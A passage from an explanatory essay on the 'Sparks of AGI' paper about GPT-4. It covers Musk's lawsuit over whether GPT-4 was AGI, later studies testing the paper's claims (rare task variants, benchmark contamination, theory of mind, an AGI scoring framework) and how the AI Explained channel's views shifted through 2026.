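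Thompson also reported that the paper originally had a bolder title, *First Contact With an AGI System*. He called this an exclusive and said that Microsoft "chose to censor" the title, but he did not say how he knew. The report is plausible, since Bubeck and Lee had been unsure how to describe the system and authors often change titles before publishing. The accusation of censorship has less support, because Thompson gave no evidence that anyone had forced the authors to change the title. If the draft title was real, the team considered presenting GPT-4 as a finished AGI and then settled on a weaker claim.

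### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Eleven months after the paper came out, Elon Musk filed a lawsuit asking a San Francisco court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI (Musk, *Complaint*, 2024). Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had agreed with him to develop AGI as a non-profit for the benefit of humanity, and to keep the technology open unless safety required otherwise.

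Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. According to Musk, the licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so Microsoft had no right to GPT-4 if it was AGI. He also said that OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI.

Musk relied on the Sparks paper to argue that GPT-4 had reached AGI. He quoted its phrase "early (yet still incomplete) version" four times, each time attributing it to Microsoft's "own" researchers or scientists. He also cited the paper's comparisons of GPT-4 with ChatGPT, as well as GPT-4's exam results, including the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier exam.

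The paper supports less than Musk claimed. He included the word "incomplete" in his quotations but still wrote that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI". He could make this claim partly because he defined AGI loosely, as a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 comes much closer to meeting that definition than to meeting the one in OpenAI's charter. Freethink also objected that good exam results do not by themselves indicate AGI.

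Musk had to justify asking a court, rather than OpenAI's board, to decide the question. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. Musk argued that the new directors lacked expertise in AI, and that Microsoft's financial interest gave them "every reason to delay" finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

Musk's account of Microsoft's licence complicates the suspicion that the authors called GPT-4 an early AGI for Microsoft's benefit. The claim was useful publicity, but under the licence he described, Microsoft would lose its rights to GPT-4 if a court accepted the claim. The technology writer M.G. Siegler expected OpenAI and Microsoft to argue that GPT-4 was not AGI and that the paper was flawed, which would have meant Microsoft disowning the work of its own head of research.

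Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, doubted that the email Musk offered as proof of an agreement amounted to a contract. The ethics professor Catherine Flick thought a court's definition of AGI would convince only its most extreme adherents.

Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months later (SiliconANGLE, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*, 2026). His main claims at trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Gulf News, *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*, 2026). The jury heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for two hours (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late.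 The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal).

The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. The jurors did not consider whether Musk's allegations were true, so the verdict did not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk said he would appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

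## How the claims and the channel's view held up, 2023 to 2026

Researchers outside Microsoft began running controlled tests of GPT-4 in 2023. They had access only to the public versions, so their results show how well the paper's conclusions applied to those versions.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

GPT-4 learned by predicting text from the internet, so it might do better at tasks that appear there often. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pairs of tasks that need the same skill but differ in how common they are online.

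One task was to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 got 33% of these right. When the researchers changed the instruction to multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, a formula with no special use, it got none right. GPT-4 could join the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3%. It spelled 99.9% of the words correctly in a separate test, so trouble identifying letters is unlikely to explain the difference.

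The most striking results came from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, both of which are common online. It decoded only 2% with a shift of two, although a person who can shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that GPT-4 would favour likely-sounding answers even when only one answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, a rule for combining probabilities,

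P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Only one message fits a given piece of coded text, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other message. How common the message is in ordinary writing, P(output), should then make no difference. But if the model estimates P(input | output) imperfectly, several messages remain possible and the most ordinary one has an advantage. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences and 13% of those that were jumbled words.

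These results weaken the case "Sparks of AGI" made for general ability, since success at one version of a task was poor evidence that GPT-4 could do a slightly different one. They also fit one of that paper's own findings, that GPT-4 used reversed text functions as if they were ordinary ones. McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts. They acknowledged that asking for written steps can raise scores considerably, and they did not argue that the rare tasks were impossible for language models. But "Sparks of AGI" had claimed strong performance without special prompting, and plain prompts are a fair test of that claim.

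### Programming problems from after the training cutoff

The Microsoft team had worried about contamination and used new LeetCode problems to avoid it. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, showed that the worry was justified. They collected 6,738 problems that the programming contest site Codeforces released before GPT-4's stated training cutoff in September 2021, and 1,378 that it released later. They counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

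If GPT-4 was partly relying on memory, it should have done better on problems with many copies on GitHub, but only on those from before the cutoff. The researchers found this pattern. For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by 4.5%. For later problems, it did not raise the odds. The effect before the cutoff is small, enough to turn a 50% chance of passing into about 51%.

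The effect was much larger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, where the same rise in GitHub presence increased the odds by 47.8%. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 puzzles from after the cutoff. People normally solve these puzzles by writing a program, but the researchers asked GPT-4 for the answer alone, so the result is weak evidence of how well it programs. It does suggest that many of GPT-4's correct answers to older puzzles came from memory.

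GPT-4's mock job interviews are therefore weaker evidence than they first appeared, and the team's precaution with LeetCode looks wise. But GPT-4 still did better on easy new Codeforces problems than on hard ones, as a human programmer would, so memorization was not the whole explanation for its coding results.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports a similar drop for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, which solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its training cutoff and 32.8% of later ones. The model's scores in Haskell and OCaml, two languages with much less code online, were low but stable. If the newer tasks had been harder, those scores would probably have fallen too, unless they were already too low to fall much.

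### Stories about what other people believe

Some later tests gave more support to the paper's claim that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 1,907 people. They wrote new versions of published stories so that GPT-4 could not repeat answers from its training text. GPT-4 matched people at following false beliefs and did better at recognising irony and hints.

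GPT-4 did worse on faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, without knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 recognized that the remark was hurtful but answered that it was unclear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly every time. They concluded that it had made the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

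Small changes to the stories exposed a more serious problem. In a standard test, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, so the reader should infer that she loves jam. In an altered version, the container is transparent, so Anna can see the ice cream and the reader should infer that she loves ice cream. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 got only about 20% of these altered stories right. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so GPT-4 was consistently following the label.

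Pi and colleagues then added one piece of information at a time to find out where GPT-4 went wrong. Stating that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. The score rose to 40% when they added that Anna looked at the container, and to 90% when they added that she also recognised what was inside. GPT-4 could use what it was told about Anna's knowledge, but it often failed to infer what she knew from what she could see.

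People also failed on half of the alterations when Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 participants. GPT-4's results on the altered stories still count against Bubeck's remark that he could not really distinguish GPT-4 from an adult. So does a study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks for the study. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as a six-year-old, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

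Newer models had mixed results on these tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compares GPT-4o with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. On one set of reworded stories, o1-preview scored 100% when a character had a false belief, up from 38.5% for GPT-4o, but 36% when the belief was true, down from 80.5%. o1-preview may have learned to treat such stories as trick questions.

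### Scoring GPT-4 against a definition of AGI

Each of these tests covers one ability, but the dispute over the AGI label was about all of them together. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle it with a score. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, who had attacked the Sparks paper as untestable, was a co-author.

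They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of intelligence based on about a century of cognitive testing. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. A grader gives the AI system tasks for each skill and adds up the points, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
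|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 lost 20 points because it could not process images or sound. Excluding those two abilities, it scored 27 out of 80, or about 34%, so its low score is not mainly due to handling only text. It scored zero for storing new memories, which is consistent with Bubeck's account of its limits. GPT-5 also scored zero on this.

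The zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes theory of mind and planning, is harder to reconcile with the other studies. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside in a shop, and the grader asks whether she is likely to know about the mould. To answer, a model has to work out what Mary can see, which is close to the inference GPT-4 missed in the stories about transparent containers. The zero is compatible with good results on the standard stories but doesn't reflect them.

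Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. Emily Bender's objection to treating intelligence as one quantity also applies to this score, which comes from the same tradition of testing as the definition in "Sparks of AGI". "Sparks of AGI" called GPT-4 an "early" and "incomplete" AGI. The 27% score supports "incomplete", but it can't show whether "early" was right, because nobody had said what score an early AGI should get.

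### The channel turns more sceptical

Philip remained enthusiastic about GPT-4 in the weeks after the Sparks video. In April 2023 he published *GPT 4 Can Improve Itself*, about a method called Reflexion in which GPT-4 reviews its failed attempts and tries again. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 67% to 88%.

Philip mentioned the Sparks team only in passing, noting that some viewers had pointed out that GPT-4 had already scored 82% in the team's tests. He asked Reflexion's lead author about this and suggested that different prompts or the Sparks team's access to the "raw" model might explain it. He argued that only the relative gain mattered and that GPT-4 could improve from either starting point. But the relative gain depends heavily on the starting point. Reaching 88% removes almost two thirds of the failures when starting from 67%, but one third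 when starting from 82%. He cited no test of Reflexion on the version that scored 82%.

Philip also tried the idea himself by asking GPT-4 for a poem in which every word began with E. The first attempt had some mistakes, but when he asked whether it met the assignment, GPT-4 apologised and wrote a better one. It was less successful with a probability quiz that was supposed to have one correct answer per question. One question offered both 8/52 and 2/13, which are equal. GPT-4 pointed this out only after Philip reminded it of the rule, and then misidentified one of the matching options.

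He described this as models "learning how to learn" and said GPT-4 would keep getting smarter even if the world paused AI development. This overstated the result, because Reflexion improves answers within a session but doesn't change the model, so the gains don't carry over to later sessions.

By June 2024 his view had changed. In *AI Won't Be AGI, Until It Can At Least Do This*, he said that GPT-4 was not an AGI and that AI of its generation "isn't even close". His main evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In Philip's example, the rule was to fill in the little squares with a darker blue. Most people can see this quickly, but GPT-4 could not.

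Philip explained the failure by comparing a model's reasoning to a collection of computer programs. On this account, GPT-4 could recall a program from its training but could not write a new one for an unfamiliar problem. He concluded that a model could not give a solution it had not seen in training. That is too strong, because Strachan and colleagues had just reported that GPT-4 did well on stories they had written themselves, and McCoy and colleagues had claimed only that unfamiliar tasks were harder. ARC is good evidence of a serious weakness in abstract reasoning, but one kind of puzzle cannot show that GPT-4 only recalled solutions.

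He said that nothing in the research suggested AGI was imminent, but that AI was not all hype, and he described six ways to improve on simply making models larger. One team reached 34% on ARC puzzles by training a small model further on variations of each puzzle just before it answered. Chollet said that without this extra training, the score was 1% or 2%. In another project, GPT-4 proposed plans for stacking blocks, a conventional program checked them, and GPT-4 revised them. This method succeeded 82% of the time.

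Philip also created his own test, SimpleBench, which he describes as revealing the remaining gap between language models' reasoning and people's. A test built to find a gap is useful for correcting inflated claims, but it can't measure everything a model does well. In February 2026, Philip announced a new SimpleBench record in a video about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The video's title referred to "the Downfall of Benchmarks".

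### From "isn't even close" to "awfully close"

In February 2025, eight months after the ARC video, Philip published *AGI*, whose full title includes the words "gets close". Sam Altman had just defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Philip joked that this was Altman's fifth or perhaps fifteenth definition, but said that by that definition "we are getting awfully close".

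The change was partly in the definition, since Altman's wording is looser than the standard Philip had used in 2024, but AI had also changed. OpenAI's o3 ranked 175th among programmers on Codeforces, and Altman said the company had an internal model ranked 50th. OpenAI had trained these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the approaches that work after it tries many. Philip argued that the models were no longer just imitating people and would soon be able to do any task with a checkable answer. This is consistent with his 2024 argument that larger models alone would not be enough, but his statement that nothing suggested AGI was imminent had held up less well.

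He also described an experiment by Stanford researchers that recalls the Sparks paper's arithmetic tests. They trained a fairly small model on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions. Whenever the model was about to stop, they added the word "wait", which made it continue and check its work. It became competitive with OpenAI's o1 in science and competition mathematics, for less than $50 of computing time. By 2025, developers were training models to write out their steps at length.

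In December 2025, AI Explained's *Gemini Exponential, Demis Hassabis’ ‘Proto-AGI’ coming, but …* discussed "proto-AGI", a new term from Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, for a system on the way to AGI. The "but" in the title suggests that Philip had reservations. The episode has chapters on a flaw in Google's latest model and on "minimal AGI". "Proto-AGI" resembles Bubeck's "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI, and both terms leave open how much a system can lack and still be called AGI.

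### The position in 2026

Three years after the Sparks paper, the label "AGI" was still in dispute. In March 2026 Philip published a video on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC test, which he described as extremely difficult. The video's description links to a Forbes article reporting that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, thought AGI had already arrived.

Philip's methods had changed less than his views. In April 2026 he covered a 244-page report on Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. He wrote that he had read it in full, without an AI summary, and picked out more than 30 highlights, at least twice as many as he took from the Sparks paper.

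Researchers can't always rerun tests on older models. Pi and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their follow-up experiments because OpenAI had retired the version they had used. Once OpenAI withdraws a version of GPT-4 from its API, the service that lets programs send prompts to a model, outside researchers can't run new tests on that version. They can still reanalyse saved answers, which McCoy and colleagues, among others, have published. A newer model is a poor substitute, partly because it is more capable and partly because the Sparks paper's tasks have been online since March 2023. A model that draws a unicorn in TikZ today may have been trained on text about the original test.
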